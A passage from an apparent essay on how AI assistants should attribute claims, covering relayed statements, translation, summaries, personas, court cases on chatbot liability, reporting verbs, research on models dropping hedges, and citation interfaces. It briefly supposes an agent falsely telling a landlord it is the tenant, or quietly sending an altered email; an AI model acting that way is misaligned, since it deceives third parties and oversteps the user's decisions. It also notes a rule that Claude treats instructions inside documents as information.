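The constitution similarly allows answers within a framework that is clear from context. If someone asks what the Tower card means in tarot, the model can give the card's traditional meaning without adding that cards don't predict the future. Answering doesn't claim that tarot works, and the user can still ask whether it does. Anthropic takes much the same position as OpenAI on instructions inside documents, and has Claude treat them as information about the document, not as commands.

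The distinction between sincere and performative assertion fits essays and role-play well, but it is awkward for relayed statements. When an assistant writes "The manufacturer warns that these tablets cause drowsiness", it sincerely asserts that the manufacturer gives this warning, but it asserts neither sincerely nor performatively that the tablets cause drowsiness. Much of what a search assistant writes is like this, so a developer still has to decide when relaying a claim is enough and when the user needs to know whether the assistant accepts it.

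Whether something is "clear from context" also depends on what context the reader can see. OpenAI points out that when a developer builds an application on its models, the assistant can't tell how its output relates to what the end user sees. An application might discard the question about tarot and print only the answer, "The Tower means that a sudden upheaval is coming". A developer who does this should add to the answer that this is the card's meaning in tarot, because the model couldn't know the question would be removed.

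### How much to attribute

Both companies leave room for disagreement about how often an assistant should name its sources. Some people think it should attribute almost everything it didn't work out itself. One argument for this is that readers can discount a claim from an interested party only if they know who made it. A better argument is that assistants are poor judges of what is settled. Copilot, for example, presented the White House's account of its tariffs as a neutral description. If an assistant may omit the source whenever it considers a claim uncontroversial, it will do so even when it has failed to notice a controversy. A popular assistant also repeats its mistakes to many people, and naming its sources gives them at least a chance to notice that the sources disagree.

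The other side replies that constant attribution lets an assistant avoid taking a position. Someone who asks whether she should pay her landlord wants a judgement, and three attributed opinions don't give her one. Choosing which opinions to quote is itself a judgement, so an assistant that quotes four critics of a policy and one supporter has taken a position without stating it or having to defend it. Naming a source also helps readers less than it seems to. "The Alaska Independent" meant little to readers who didn't know who published it, and Meta AI's mention of Le Point made a fabricated story more believable.

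The case against constant attribution is stronger for settled facts. "According to NASA, the Earth orbits the Sun" makes an established fact sound like one agency's opinion. Askell and colleagues want Claude to say so plainly where the evidence is clear, even if some people won't welcome it. A citation can let readers check the fact without changing the sentence. But the assistant should still name the source of a number that depends on somebody's method. The Geological Survey's 35% probability for the Myanmar earthquake came from a particular model, and without the Survey's name it would look like a measurement.

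Contested political claims need more attribution, but political questions often have a factual part that an assistant can settle. The Office of the United States Trade Representative published its formula for the tariffs in April 2025. In effect, the formula divided America's goods deficit with a country by America's imports from that country, and the government then generally halved the result. The formula doesn't include foreign tariffs. An assistant that has read it can therefore say in its own voice that the calculation didn't measure what other countries charge, and attribute to the White House the claim that it did.

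Whether the tariffs were wise is a different kind of question, because people who agree on all the figures may still weigh higher prices against factory jobs differently. Anthropic's default is for Claude to give balanced information on hot-button issues and generally not to volunteer opinions. This deliberately denies the user a judgement, which seems reasonable in politics because she is as entitled as anyone to decide what matters to her, and because one company's model could otherwise nudge millions of voters in the same direction.

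The same reticence would work poorly for medical advice. The woman with the hay fever tablets can't easily judge for herself whether to drive on Saturday. She benefits from knowing that the warning comes from the manufacturer, which has a legal interest in warning broadly, but she also needs an answer. "The manufacturer warns against driving until you know how the tablets affect you, and I'd take the train" gives her both. If she adds that her doctor said driving was fine, the assistant, which hasn't examined her, should relay both positions without overruling either and suggest asking whether the doctor knew about the new tablets. In an emergency, the advice should come before its source, so someone who describes the signs of a stroke should first read "call an ambulance now".

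On balance, an assistant should name a source when knowing it would change how much a reader trusts the claim, and should add its own judgement when the user wants one and it has grounds for one. The assistant could still misjudge what is settled, since it has to decide when a name would matter. A cautious developer can reduce this risk by requiring the assistant to name the source whenever the only support for a claim comes from a party with a stake in it, such as a government explaining its own policy or a company describing its own product.

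### Speaking in someone else's first person

Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in OpenAI's Spec have overdetermined answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Four everyday tasks are difficult because the assistant writes sentences that look like its own but are somebody else's, or the reverse.

Translation is the easiest case. If a landlord writes in Polish that he will keep the deposit, the English version should read "I will keep your deposit", since the assistant answers only for the accuracy of the translation. Under OpenAI's rules, its models should transform text that a user supplies, including unpleasant text they wouldn't write unprompted, apart from a narrow class of prohibited content.

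When an assistant translates a landlord's Polish email for a tenant, it shouldn't soften a threat or correct a date in the translation, because that would attribute to the landlord words he didn't write. It should put any corrections in a separate note that the tenant can't mistake for part of the email. It should also add a note if a Polish phrase could mean either "I may keep" or "I will keep", because the assistant chooses which meaning the translation gives.

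When an assistant summarizes a text it thinks is false, it has to decide whether to say so. Suppose a user asks for a summary of an article claiming that a herbal tea cures diabetes. The summary has to include that claim and attribute it to the article's author, because softening it to "may help with diabetes" would misreport the article. Whether the assistant should add its own assessment depends mostly on the possible consequences. A user with diabetes might stop taking insulin, so adding one sentence after the summary is worth the small annoyance. A researcher who has asked for summaries of fifty such articles for a study of health misinformation doesn't need a correction after each one.

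The assistant should also consider that the article might be right, because recent news can look fabricated to a model trained before it happened. If an article reports that a prime minister has resigned, and the model's training data shows her in office, the assistant should search before calling the article false. If it can't search, it should say that the report conflicts with its training data and give the date that data ends, so the user can see that the assistant's information may be outdated.

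In role-play, the user normally knows that the words belong to a character. If she has set up a story about a poisoner, she can read his boasts about his methods without taking them as the assistant's views. But if she steps outside the story to ask, "Wait, is that plant really poisonous?", she wants a sincere answer, and the assistant should give a correct one even if the character confidently said otherwise.

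A persona chosen by the operator is different because the customer hasn't agreed to any fiction. If the pharmacy names its chatbot "Dr Anna" and the chatbot writes "in my twenty years of practice", the statement is false and nothing marks it as a performance, so a customer may reasonably believe that a doctor is advising her. Playing real people carries another risk. A user can ask an assistant to answer as Viktor Orbán, know that the answer is invented, and post a screenshot that other people take for a real quotation. A label inside the reply, such as "an imagined answer", is more likely to appear in the screenshot than a remark made earlier in the conversation.

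Messages in the user's name reverse the problem, because the assistant's words become the user's statement. When the tenant reads and signs a letter about the leak, she adopts what it says, so the assistant should make it easy for her to see what that is. If she never gave the date of the first leak, the draft should leave a gap for it, and if the assistant has strengthened "a bit damp" to "serious water damage", it should tell her. Its opinion of the letter belongs outside the draft. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes from the new Spec, OpenAI gives the example of a user who might later regret an angry email. The model can raise this and help her reflect, but it should not quietly send a politer version, because that would treat its guess about what she will eventually want as a decision she has already made.

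When an agent messages a landlord without showing the tenant the message first, she has no chance to adopt the words as her own, but the landlord will still read them as hers. A sensible limit is to let the agent state in her name only what she has told it or what it finds in documents she has approved for the purpose, and to have it ask her before it admits fault, accuses anyone or agrees to pay. If the landlord asks whether he is talking to the tenant herself, the agent should not say yes. He sincerely wants to know, so claiming to be her would be a lie by the assistant, even if the message is signed with her name.

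### When the operator has to answer for it

Courts have to decide who is responsible for a sentence even when nobody has settled whether a chatbot can assert anything. Under German law, someone who passes on another person's claim makes it their own (*sich zu eigen machen*) if a reasonable reader, looking at the whole presentation, would think they were taking responsibility for it. In 2017 the Federal Court of Justice applied this rule to the operator of a website that published reviews of clinics. After a clinic complained about one review, the operator checked and changed the text without consulting the patient who had written it. The court held that the operator had made the review its own by doing so.

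In September 2025 the Hamburg Regional Court applied the doctrine to xAI. Grok had claimed on X that the German campaign group Campact, which relies on donations, was funded with taxpayers' money. The court granted Campact a preliminary injunction because it considered xAI to have adopted the claim by letting it appear on Grok's account. In Goffman's terms, the court treated xAI as the principal and did not need to decide who the author was.

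The order is narrow. It came in urgent proceedings, before any full trial, and concerned a public post under a company's own account. A court might take a different view of what the operator had published if the claim had appeared in a private chat. Grok also stated the claim as fact, so the order doesn't settle how a court would treat the wording "some users on X say that Campact receives taxpayers' money".

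In the same month, the Frankfurt Regional Court refused a doctors' association's request to stop Google from displaying an AI Overview about penis-lengthening surgery. The association considered the search summary wrong, but the court didn't find it false when read as a whole. It did accept that a false summary could in principle amount to unlawful obstruction under competition law. The court's reading of the whole text suggests that a qualification further down can count in an operator's favour. This standard is more generous than NPR's, under which Meta AI failed for not expressing doubt until the sixth paragraph.

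Two North American cases turned on what the reader could reasonably believe. In one, a British Columbia tribunal ordered Air Canada in 2024 to compensate Jake Moffatt after its chatbot told him he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct rule. Air Canada argued that Moffatt should have followed the link, and suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected both arguments and saw no reason why a customer should trust one part of the airline's website more than another. Citing the correct page therefore didn't protect the operator when its assistant contradicted that page.

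In May 2025, OpenAI won a case in Georgia brought by the radio host Mark Walters. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it invented an accusation that Walters had embezzled money and attributed it to a real court document. The judge ruled for OpenAI partly because the journalist had seen warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong and didn't believe the accusation, and partly because Walters had shown neither fault nor damages. Moffatt, by contrast, had relied on a company's chatbot for that company's own policy and had lost money. A general warning about errors is likely to protect an operator less when its assistant answers questions about the operator's own business.

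Naming a source won't always protect an operator from liability. In American defamation law, a person who repeats a libel is generally as liable as the one who first published it, with exceptions such as fair reports of court proceedings. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields online services from liability for information that others provide, but at the end of 2025 it was still unclear how far this protection covers text that an AI system composes from other people's pages. The solar company Wolf River Electric has sued Google in Minnesota over an AI Overview that falsely stated that the state's attorney general was suing the company.

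The assistant should at least attribute any damaging claim about a named person to its source. If it has found an accusation on only one website and has no other reason to believe it, it can often answer the user's question without repeating the accusation. When the user asks about the accusation itself, the assistant should say who made it and what evidence it has found, without judging whether the accusation is true.

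## Wording that shows whose claim it is

After an assistant has decided whether to assert a claim or attribute it, it has to word the answer so that readers can tell which it did. Journalists and academics developed most of the conventions for this long before chatbots.

Larkfield, a company that sells hibiscus tea, says on its website that the tea "lowers blood pressure within a week". Further down the page, Ruth Hale, a nutritionist who works for Larkfield, says, "Hibiscus may modestly lower blood pressure in some adults." A customer named Colin adds, "I threw my tablets away after ten days." Larkfield gives no measurements. A man who takes tablets for high blood pressure sends an assistant the link and asks whether he can stop taking them if he drinks the tea.

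A bad answer might run as follows.

| Sentence | Who seems to be speaking | Whose claim it is |
|---|---|---|
| "This tea lowers blood pressure within a week." | The assistant | Larkfield's |
| "Nutritionists confirm that it works." | Nutritionists in general | Nobody's. One nutritionist said something weaker. |
| "Many people find they no longer need their tablets." | The assistant | Nobody's. One customer said he threw his away. |
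| "You could try it for ten days and see how you feel." | The assistant | The assistant's |

The last sentence is the most dangerous, because high blood pressure often causes no symptoms and the man could feel well while his blood pressure rose. It is also the only sentence whose speaker he would identify correctly.

The BBC and EBU published the fullest checklist of such errors, the *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), as a companion to their study of news answers. It sorts the errors into 38 types, most with real examples. Several concern who is speaking: altered quotes, quotes credited to the wrong person, quotes without quotation marks, and opinions that the assistant presents as fact or credits to the wrong party. The BBC and EBU also ask assistants to keep statements from people and organisations clearly apart from their own. The checklist describes errors, so developers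 still have to work out what the assistant should write instead.

### The conventions and how they fail

Quotation marks are for exact words only. A reader expects to find the quoted phrase in the source and to be able to hold the speaker to it. ChatGPT quoted Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, as denouncing a "stupid trade war", but he had said, "It's a very stupid thing to do." Several news outlets had reported that he denounced a "stupid" trade war, and Radio-Canada's evaluator thought ChatGPT had probably got the phrase from them. Without the quotation marks, the phrase would have been a reasonable paraphrase.

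The opposite mistake is to copy a source's words without marking them, as Perplexity did in an answer about Volodymyr Zelensky's clothes. NPR's evaluator said this could count as plagiarism. It also keeps readers from knowing whose adjectives they are reading, which matters a good deal when the source is an advertisement. Very short quotations can make the assistant seem to be sneering, as when it writes that Larkfield's tea "lowers" blood pressure. Quoting the whole phrase avoids this.

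An attribution should name the person who made the claim as well as the outlet that carried it, because readers need to judge what the speaker knows and stands to gain. Perplexity wrote "According to RTBF" about articles that the Belgian broadcaster had taken almost entirely from news agencies. In another answer, it described a cousin of US Vice President JD Vance only as a "commentator". Calling Ruth Hale "a nutritionist" would be similarly inadequate, because she works for the company whose tea she is discussing.

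Models may attribute a claim to the wrong source when one source cites another. *Measuring Large Language Models Capacity to Annotate Journalistic Sourcing* (2025) reports that models sometimes confused a document with a person it cited.

Attributing a claim to a vague source is worse than attributing it to an institution. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's NotebookLM up to 300 documents about the American attempt to ban TikTok and asked the kinds of questions a reporter would. They describe an "attribution drift" in which the tools turned a senator's opinion at a hearing into an uncontested statement about TikTok's dangers. Even when the tools hedged with a phrase such as "is seen as", they didn't say who saw it that way. The test covered only 40 answers, annotated by one person, so it doesn't show how common the pattern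 is. "Nutritionists confirm" in the bad tea answer has the same fault, and it also attributes one employee's claim to a whole profession.

Naming a speaker doesn't give the reader a way to check the claim. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) examined 368,644 chatbot exchanges and found that 31.9% of answers invoked a source or authority, but only 1.33% contained a web address. The saved records may lack links that users saw on screen, so the real gap could be smaller. But answers that invoked a source or authority were hardly more likely than others to include an address, so a developer has to ask for both the attribution and the address.

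The assistant should attribute again when the speaker changes. Swedish Television asked Perplexity why Ukraine can't join NATO. The answer included the claims that a country can't join during a war and that possible membership was a reason for Russia's invasion, but it didn't make clear that opposing sides in the war hold these positions. Perplexity had left out no facts, but a reader could take the two claims as parts of a single explanation. On Larkfield's page, the change from the company to Hale matters because she is more cautious than her employer. An answer that merges their claims makes the company sound more cautious than it is or Hale sound more promotional than she is.

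The assistant should keep the source's hedges. Hale's sentence has three: "may", "modestly" and "some adults". If the assistant drops them but keeps her name, it attributes to her a claim she avoided making. Small changes in wording can also misrepresent a source. ChatGPT wrote that Jordan Bardella, the likely successor to Marine Le Pen as her party's presidential candidate, lacked "experience", where the source had suggested that he lacked "preparation". The evaluator for the Spanish broadcaster RTVE considered the difference very relevant.

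An assistant should disclose when a source is satirical, promotional or partisan, preferably in the sentence that uses the source. "Larkfield, which sells the tea, says" is only four words longer than "Larkfield says". Perplexity once cited De Speld, a Dutch satirical site, to support an answer about Elon Musk without mentioning that it was satire. Partisan sources are harder to handle because their facts may be correct. When asked how long Vladimir Putin had been president, Gemini relied on two Kremlin pages and one from a Russian embassy. The evaluator complained that the answer left out the two constitutional changes that had helped him stay in office. Labelling the sources would have warned readers that the answer might be incomplete, but it wouldn't have supplied the missing information.

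The assistant also has to disclose interests even-handedly. If it says that Larkfield profits from the tea but quotes the manufacturer of the man's tablets without saying that the manufacturer profits from them, it has taken a side in how it labels its sources.

The assistant should introduce its inferences and advice as its own. Perplexity found nothing about Musk and a Nazi salute on 1tv.ge, the site of the Georgian broadcaster GPB, but concluded that "according to 1tv.ge, Elon Musk did not use the Nazi salute". "I found nothing about this on 1tv.ge" would have been true and more useful. "I" is usually enough to mark an inference, as in "I found no measurements on Larkfield's page, so I can't tell whether the tea works." Putting "I think" in front of everything would make settled facts sound like the assistant's opinions.

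### Where an attribution ends

Suppose the assistant writes, "According to Larkfield, the tea lowers blood pressure within a week. It contains no caffeine. You can drink it alongside your tablets." The first sentence relays the company's claim, and the second probably does too. The third could be the company's reassurance or the assistant's medical advice, and the man can't tell which.

Grammatically, "according to Larkfield" applies only to its own sentence. Readers often attribute the sentences that follow to Larkfield too, because writers who summarise a source don't name it every time. Readers stop doing this when something seems to signal a new speaker, and different readers will stop in different places.

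An attribution can also cover claims in the same sentence that the source didn't make. ChatGPT wrote that the Finnish reporter Janne Toivonen "writes that" Orbán had concentrated power by restricting media freedom and weakening the independence of the judiciary, among other things. Toivonen's article didn't discuss the independence of the judiciary, but ChatGPT attributed that claim to him by including it in the list after "writes that".

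Readers may credit an unattributed sentence to a source cited elsewhere in the answer. Perplexity named five of Putin's children without giving a source. CBC's evaluator worried that people would credit the names to CBC, because the answer cited CBC's work further down.

At least with some models, shorter sentences are less likely to contain unsupported additions. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), models had to back up clinical claims with word-for-word quotes. GPT-5.4-mini's quotes fully supported 77% of its claims in sentences under 25 words, but only 52% in sentences of 35 words or more. GPT-5-mini showed almost no difference, with 81% and 79%.

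A developer can mark the end of an attribution in several ways.

| Method | In the tea answer | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution in each sentence | "Larkfield also says that it contains no caffeine." | About four words a sentence, and a long answer becomes tedious |
| Separate paragraphs | One paragraph on Larkfield's claims, then one with the assistant's view, each naming its speaker at the start | Very few words, but a claim and the reason to doubt it end up apart |
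| Block quotation | Larkfield's own text, set apart from the answer | The most space, because the assistant can't condense the text, and an advertisement becomes the most prominent part |
| Labelled assessment | "My assessment: keep taking your tablets." | Two words, but it looks stiff in a short answer and doesn't separate Larkfield from Hale |

Block quotations work well when the exact wording of a text is in dispute, as with a clause in a lease. They are a poor choice for Larkfield's page, where the wording is the least reliable part. Separate paragraphs work well for a long summary followed by a judgement, although someone who copies only the first paragraph leaves out the judgement. The label is risky because it implies that everything above it comes from somebody else, so any inference the assistant adds to the summary is falsely attributed to the source.

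Attributing every sentence is the safest of these methods in theory, but applying it to the tea question without further thought gives an answer with too many attributions.

| Sentence | Speaker |
|---|---|
| "According to Larkfield's page, the tea 'lowers blood pressure within a week'." | Larkfield |
| "According to Ruth Hale, a nutritionist who works for Larkfield, hibiscus 'may modestly lower blood pressure in some adults'." | Hale |
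| "According to Colin, a customer, he threw his tablets away after ten days." | Colin |
| "According to health authorities, people should consult a doctor before they stop taking prescribed medicine." | Unnamed health authorities |

The man now knows who made nearly every claim, but he doesn't know whether he can stop his tablets. Colin's anecdote gets about as much space as the warning. The assistant also attributed its most important advice to unnamed authorities, when it had good reason to give that advice itself.

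A workable compromise is to name the source again when the speaker changes or when the user might act on the claim. Elsewhere, "it also says" or a pronoun is usually enough. When the assistant returns to its own view, it should show this with "I" or with direct advice such as "keep taking your tablets".

### What reporting verbs imply

The verb in an attribution can show whether the assistant accepts the claim. "Says" reveals the least, and readers see it so often that they hardly notice it. *Quotatives Indicate Decline in Objectivity in U.S. Political News* (2022) found that "say" and "tell" made up over 80% of the verbs introducing quotations in its collection of American political news.

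Other verbs signal whether the writer accepts the claim. *The Media Bias Taxonomy* (2023) describes factive verbs, such as "realised", which presuppose that what follows is true. "Larkfield points out that its tea lowers blood pressure" therefore endorses the claim even though it names the speaker. "Shows" and "confirms" have the same effect. "Claims" suggests doubt, and the taxonomy lists it as an example of wording that subtly affects how believable a position seems. An assistant that writes "Larkfield claims" but "the drug company says" tells the reader whom to trust without giving a reason. If it has a reason, it should state it in a separate clause, where the reader can assess it.

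Ivey Business School's *Words to Avoid* warns writers that "according to" casts doubt on the source's credibility. That seems too strong for most uses, though the phrase does sound suspicious before something a speaker obviously knows, such as "according to Colin, his name is Colin". The guide's advice on "felt" and "believe" is more useful. Writers can't read minds, so they should report what someone said. The assistant should likewise report what Hale said about hibiscus, since it doesn't know what she believes.

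"Suggests" signals that the evidence is limited, and people seem to prefer it for single studies. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) asked people and chatbots how to report a statistically significant finding with a medium-sized effect. Of the human participants, 64% preferred "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment", and only 6% chose the bare "XYZ is an effective treatment". ChatGPT-5 chose the bare claim in 52% of its responses, explaining in one that "overly attributing the claim to the study itself can dilute the message". DeepSeek was closer to the human participants, choosing "suggests" in 56% of its responses.

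These were answers to a question about wording, and a model may write differently when it summarises a real study. But ChatGPT's explanation describes the reasoning that leads a model to relay claims without attribution. Participants in the same experiment rated conclusions with "might" or "the study suggests" as slightly less credible than bare ones, and conclusions in the past tense, which describe what happened in one study, as slightly more credible. When the source reports a single study, "lowered blood pressure in the trial" may therefore be better than "may lower blood pressure".

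There is less research on how models choose between neutral, approving and sceptical wording. The closest evidence concerns academic citations. In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed the sentences that contained citations from 1,746 papers on language technology and had six models write replacements. In the human sentences, 19% of citations contrasted the cited work with the paper's own or disagreed with it, compared with 11% to 17% in the models' sentences. The models replaced 12.5% to 31% of the contrasting citations with supporting ones, but only about 4% to 8% of the supporting citations with contrasting ones.

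The result shows that the models lean towards approval when the context leaves the choice open. They weren't misreporting a criticism they had been shown, because they chose which papers to cite and never saw the sentences they were replacing. An assistant's choice is often open too, because a page like Larkfield's doesn't determine which verb it should use.

An assistant can copy the source's verb. *CREDENCE* (2026), which describes a system for splitting text into single claims, instructs its models to keep the reporting verb and never to rewrite reported intentions as facts, so "Larkfield says it will test the tea" can't become "Larkfield tested the tea". This works well for verbs that describe what a speaker did, such as "denied" or "warned". But if Larkfield has written "Ruth Hale confirms that our tea works", the assistant should use "says", because keeping "confirms" would adopt the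 company's endorsement of its own employee.

Attributing verbs such as "says" may influence a model less than a person. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) measured how much new statements changed models' probability estimates. Introducing a statement with "Someone said that" instead of "Here is something else you learned" reduced the change by only about 5% to 25%. If one model summarises Larkfield's page for another, "Larkfield says" may therefore do little to stop the second model from treating the claim as fact.

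### How summaries drop hedges and widen conclusions

An assistant can name the right speaker and use a neutral verb but still overstate the claim. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. They looked for three changes: results about particular people turned into general statements, past-tense findings put into the present tense, and descriptions turned into recommendations.

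One study reported that a weekly dose of the drug dulaglutide improved blood sugar control more than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients and left out the dose, the comparison and the time limit. Changes from description to advice were much rarer, but they matter most here because they create a recommendation the source may never have made. In one case, researchers wrote that their results supported using the Mediterranean diet in patients with heart disease, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that the diet "should be considered as a preferred dietary approach".

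DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 broadened conclusions in 26% to 73% of their summaries, depending on the model and prompt. Claude's summaries didn't differ significantly from the originals. On full medical articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in those that experts wrote for a medical journal's digest. Peters and Chin-Yee didn't judge whether the evidence justified the broader versions, so some of the changes may be harmless, such as putting an accurate statement about statins in the present tense.

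The newest models they tested date from early 2025, but later models have a related problem. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had models paraphrase scientific findings or rewrite them as news, then used another model to judge whether the result sounded more or less certain. In the news task, certainty changed in 44% to 75% of outputs from the five main models. Across the tests, most models raised it 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. Among larger models, Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 56% of findings in the news task and GPT-5.4 changed 46%, although GPT-5.4 lowered it more often than it raised it.

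People who judged pairs of these texts often disagreed about which sounded more certain, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. The examples are more reliable. Claude and Gemini tended to add wording such as "Scientists have" and "discovered", which attributed the claim but also removed the doubt. A check for only a named speaker would count that as an improvement.

Repeated paraphrasing can make more of a source's claims sound too certain. When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased sentences from radiology reports, it had raised the certainty of 20% of them after one round and 40% after five. An agent that summarises its own notes several times during a long task could make them sound more certain in the same way.

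Spoken sources may lose a different kind of hedge when summarized. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) found that summaries of Japanese health videos contained fewer conversational hedges than the transcripts but a higher rate of formal ones. A speaker who was plainly guessing could therefore come across as a careful expert, and counting words like "may" wouldn't reveal the change.

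Asking for accuracy in general terms doesn't seem to help much. In Peters and Chin-Yee's test, telling models not to introduce inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion, though Claude was an exception. Belem and colleagues reduced the share of altered news rewrites from 64% to 42% with more specific instructions, which told models to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the original certainty. The instruction about certainty mostly evened out the errors, so that models understated claims about as often as they overstated them.

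With models set to their least random mode, Peters and Chin-Yee found fewer broad conclusions, but Belem and colleagues found more changes in certainty. They tested different models and measured different things, so both may be right, but a developer shouldn't count on that setting to solve the problem. Comparing the draft with its source is safer. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) includes suitable questions for this, such as whether a summary omits "may" or "suggests", and whether it turns one study's claim into a broader consensus.

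### A good answer about the tea

The man asked whether he could stop his tablets, so a good answer starts there.

| Sentence | Speaker |
|---|---|
| "No, don't stop your tablets because of this tea." | The assistant, giving advice |
| "Larkfield, which sells it, says that it 'lowers blood pressure within a week', but I found no measurements on its page." | Larkfield up to "week", then the assistant |
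| "Ruth Hale, a nutritionist who works for Larkfield, says only that hibiscus 'may modestly lower blood pressure in some adults'." | Hale, except for "only", which is the assistant's comparison |
| "High blood pressure often causes no symptoms, so feeling well wouldn't tell you that the tea was working." | The assistant, drawing an inference from general medical knowledge |
| "If you'd like to drink it as well, I'd ask your pharmacist first, because it could add to the effect of your tablets." | The assistant, giving advice |

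The second sentence combines statements from two speakers, which the over-attributed answer avoided. This is useful here because the reason for doubt comes directly after Larkfield's claim, and "but I found" shows where that claim ends. The fourth sentence has no attribution because the general fact in it doesn't depend on any one party's word.

The answer leaves out Colin's remark because it gives no evidence that the tea worked, and repeating it might encourage the man to copy him. If the man asks about the remark, the assistant should relay it accurately and add what is missing: "Colin writes that he threw his tablets away after ten days. He doesn't say what his blood pressure was afterwards."

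## Showing sources on screen and in speech

Alongside the answer's text, the app might show the man who asked about hibiscus tea a small "1" after Larkfield's claim, a side panel listing the company's page, or a coloured box around the company's words. These signs can show whose claim he is reading when the sentence doesn't. They can also make a claim appear to come from someone who never made it, even if the answer never says "according to".

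### Links, cards, panels and typography

*Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026) examined how nine assistants displayed their references in July 2025. All nine put references inside the answer. Six also used a sidebar, five used a footer, and three used cards, which are small boxes with details of a source.

| Design | What the man can see in the tea answer | What stays unclear |
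|---|---|---|
| Numbered link | Some page bears on this sentence | Whose page it is, who made the claim there, and how much of the sentence it covers |
| Source card | The page belongs to Larkfield | Whether the company, Hale or Colin made the claim, and often which sentence the card goes with |
| Side panel with the passage highlighted | The source's exact words and the text around them | Whether the assistant accepts them |
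| Separate typography for quoted text | Where the source's words begin and end | Who wrote them, unless a name is attached, and whose claims the paraphrases are |

A numbered link takes the least space but shows the least about the speaker. A card is better, but it usually names only the publisher. Larkfield's card would look the same whether it appeared beside the company's slogan, Hale's cautious remark or Colin's story about his tablets. Such an interface makes it easy to repeat Copilot's mistake of crediting a researcher's analysis to ZDF.

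The number of sources displayed doesn't help much either. Claude gave exactly ten references in every repeated trial, which Ouyang and Narechania attribute to a fixed limit in the software. A reader could easily take ten sources in a panel as a sign of thorough research.

Highlighting the supporting passage is the most useful of these designs for a reader who wants to check. Adobe's *Review citations and source content* describes an assistant that highlights the relevant passage when the user selects a citation to one of her own files. A web citation only opens the page, so she has to find the passage herself. On Larkfield's page, the man might read the slogan at the top and stop before he reached Hale.

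Even with highlighting, a sentence without a link is ambiguous. "Keep taking your tablets" might be the assistant's own advice, or it might come from a source the assistant didn't cite. The assistant therefore has to word the sentence so that readers can tell which it is.

Typography can set quoted words apart from the rest of the text, but there is no common convention, and some designs mark the machine's words instead of the source's. *Exploring Industry Practices and Perspectives on AI Attribution in Co-Creative Use Cases*, by He and Do, mentions the writing program iA Writer, which displays AI-written text in grey. It also reports interviews with 12 people who work on AI products at a large company. The designer of one data tool used coloured dots to show which entries the AI had filled in automatically, which needed review and which a person had approved. Only people working on a draft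 could see the dots. The designer left them out of the published table to avoid overloading it, so the people who most needed to know where an entry came from couldn't tell.

Colours and italics tend to disappear when someone pastes an answer into a plain-text message. Quotation marks and names survive, so a developer should keep them even when colour or italics also mark the source.

### What people do with the links

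People rarely open the sources linked in AI search summaries. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) draws on the browsing records of 900 American adults who agreed to install a tracking app. In March 2025 they made 68,879 Google searches, of which 12,593 produced an AI summary. They clicked a link inside the summary in 1% of their visits to those pages. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary.

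The 1% is approximate. Pew Research Center reran the searches in April to see what the summaries contained, and Google may have changed some of them by then. Pew also counted clicks on only the first three links in each summary. Neither problem seems large enough to change the finding that people rarely click these links.

The summaries may have caused only part of the drop from 15% to 8%. Google showed a summary for 60% of searches that began with a word like "who" or "why", and people who ask a simple question may not need to open a page anyway. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) also notes that Google has shown snippets and similar features for more than a decade, and earlier research found that these could reduce clicks too.

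Ouyang and Narechania asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from the nine assistants, without mentioning the references. Even when judging accuracy, the students hovered over references or clicked on them less than 25% of the time with every assistant. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Satisfaction was still mostly above 4 out of 5. The sample was very small, and mouse data can't show whether someone read a card that was already visible. But the students hovered more than they clicked, which suggests putting the speaker's name and the supporting passage in the preview. Phone users would need another way to open it, since they can't hover.

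A link can make an answer more convincing even if nobody opens it. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask their own questions on a website that answered with ChatGPT. Participants saw either zero, one or five citations. For some of those who saw citations, the website replaced the real ones with links it had found for other people's questions. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

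People trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, even when the citations were random, though they trusted random citations less than relevant ones. Five citations didn't increase trust any more than one did.

Participants checked the citations for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any, or about 10%, even though they only had to point at the number to see the web address. Those who checked tended to trust the answer less. Doubtful people may check more, or what they saw may have made them doubtful, and the experiment can't separate the two. The experiment also dates from March 2024, when chatbots with citations were less familiar, and people may have become more wary since.

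The website in this experiment searched Google for pages related to each finished ChatGPT answer and attached the results, so even the relevant citations weren't where ChatGPT had found its answers. A reader who sees "[1]" after a sentence is likely to assume that the claim came from the linked page. Developers who add links this way should therefore label them as further reading, or as pages found afterwards.

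Showing sources can still help. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) gave people pairs of answers, one objectively better, and asked which was more trustworthy. Participants chose the better answer more often when they also saw an explanation, such as where the information came from or how well the facts supported it. Clarity, usefulness and what participants already knew also heavily influenced them. But the task made judging easier by giving them a second answer to compare. Someone using an ordinary chatbot usually gets one answer, and *Signals, Evidence, and Context* points out that the same assistant may make the claim, name the authority for it and describe the evidence, so the reader has to look outside the answer to check any of these.

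A developer should therefore assume that most readers will notice the links but won't read the pages behind them. This is another reason to say in the sentence itself that Larkfield sells the tea.

### Letting software supply the quoted words

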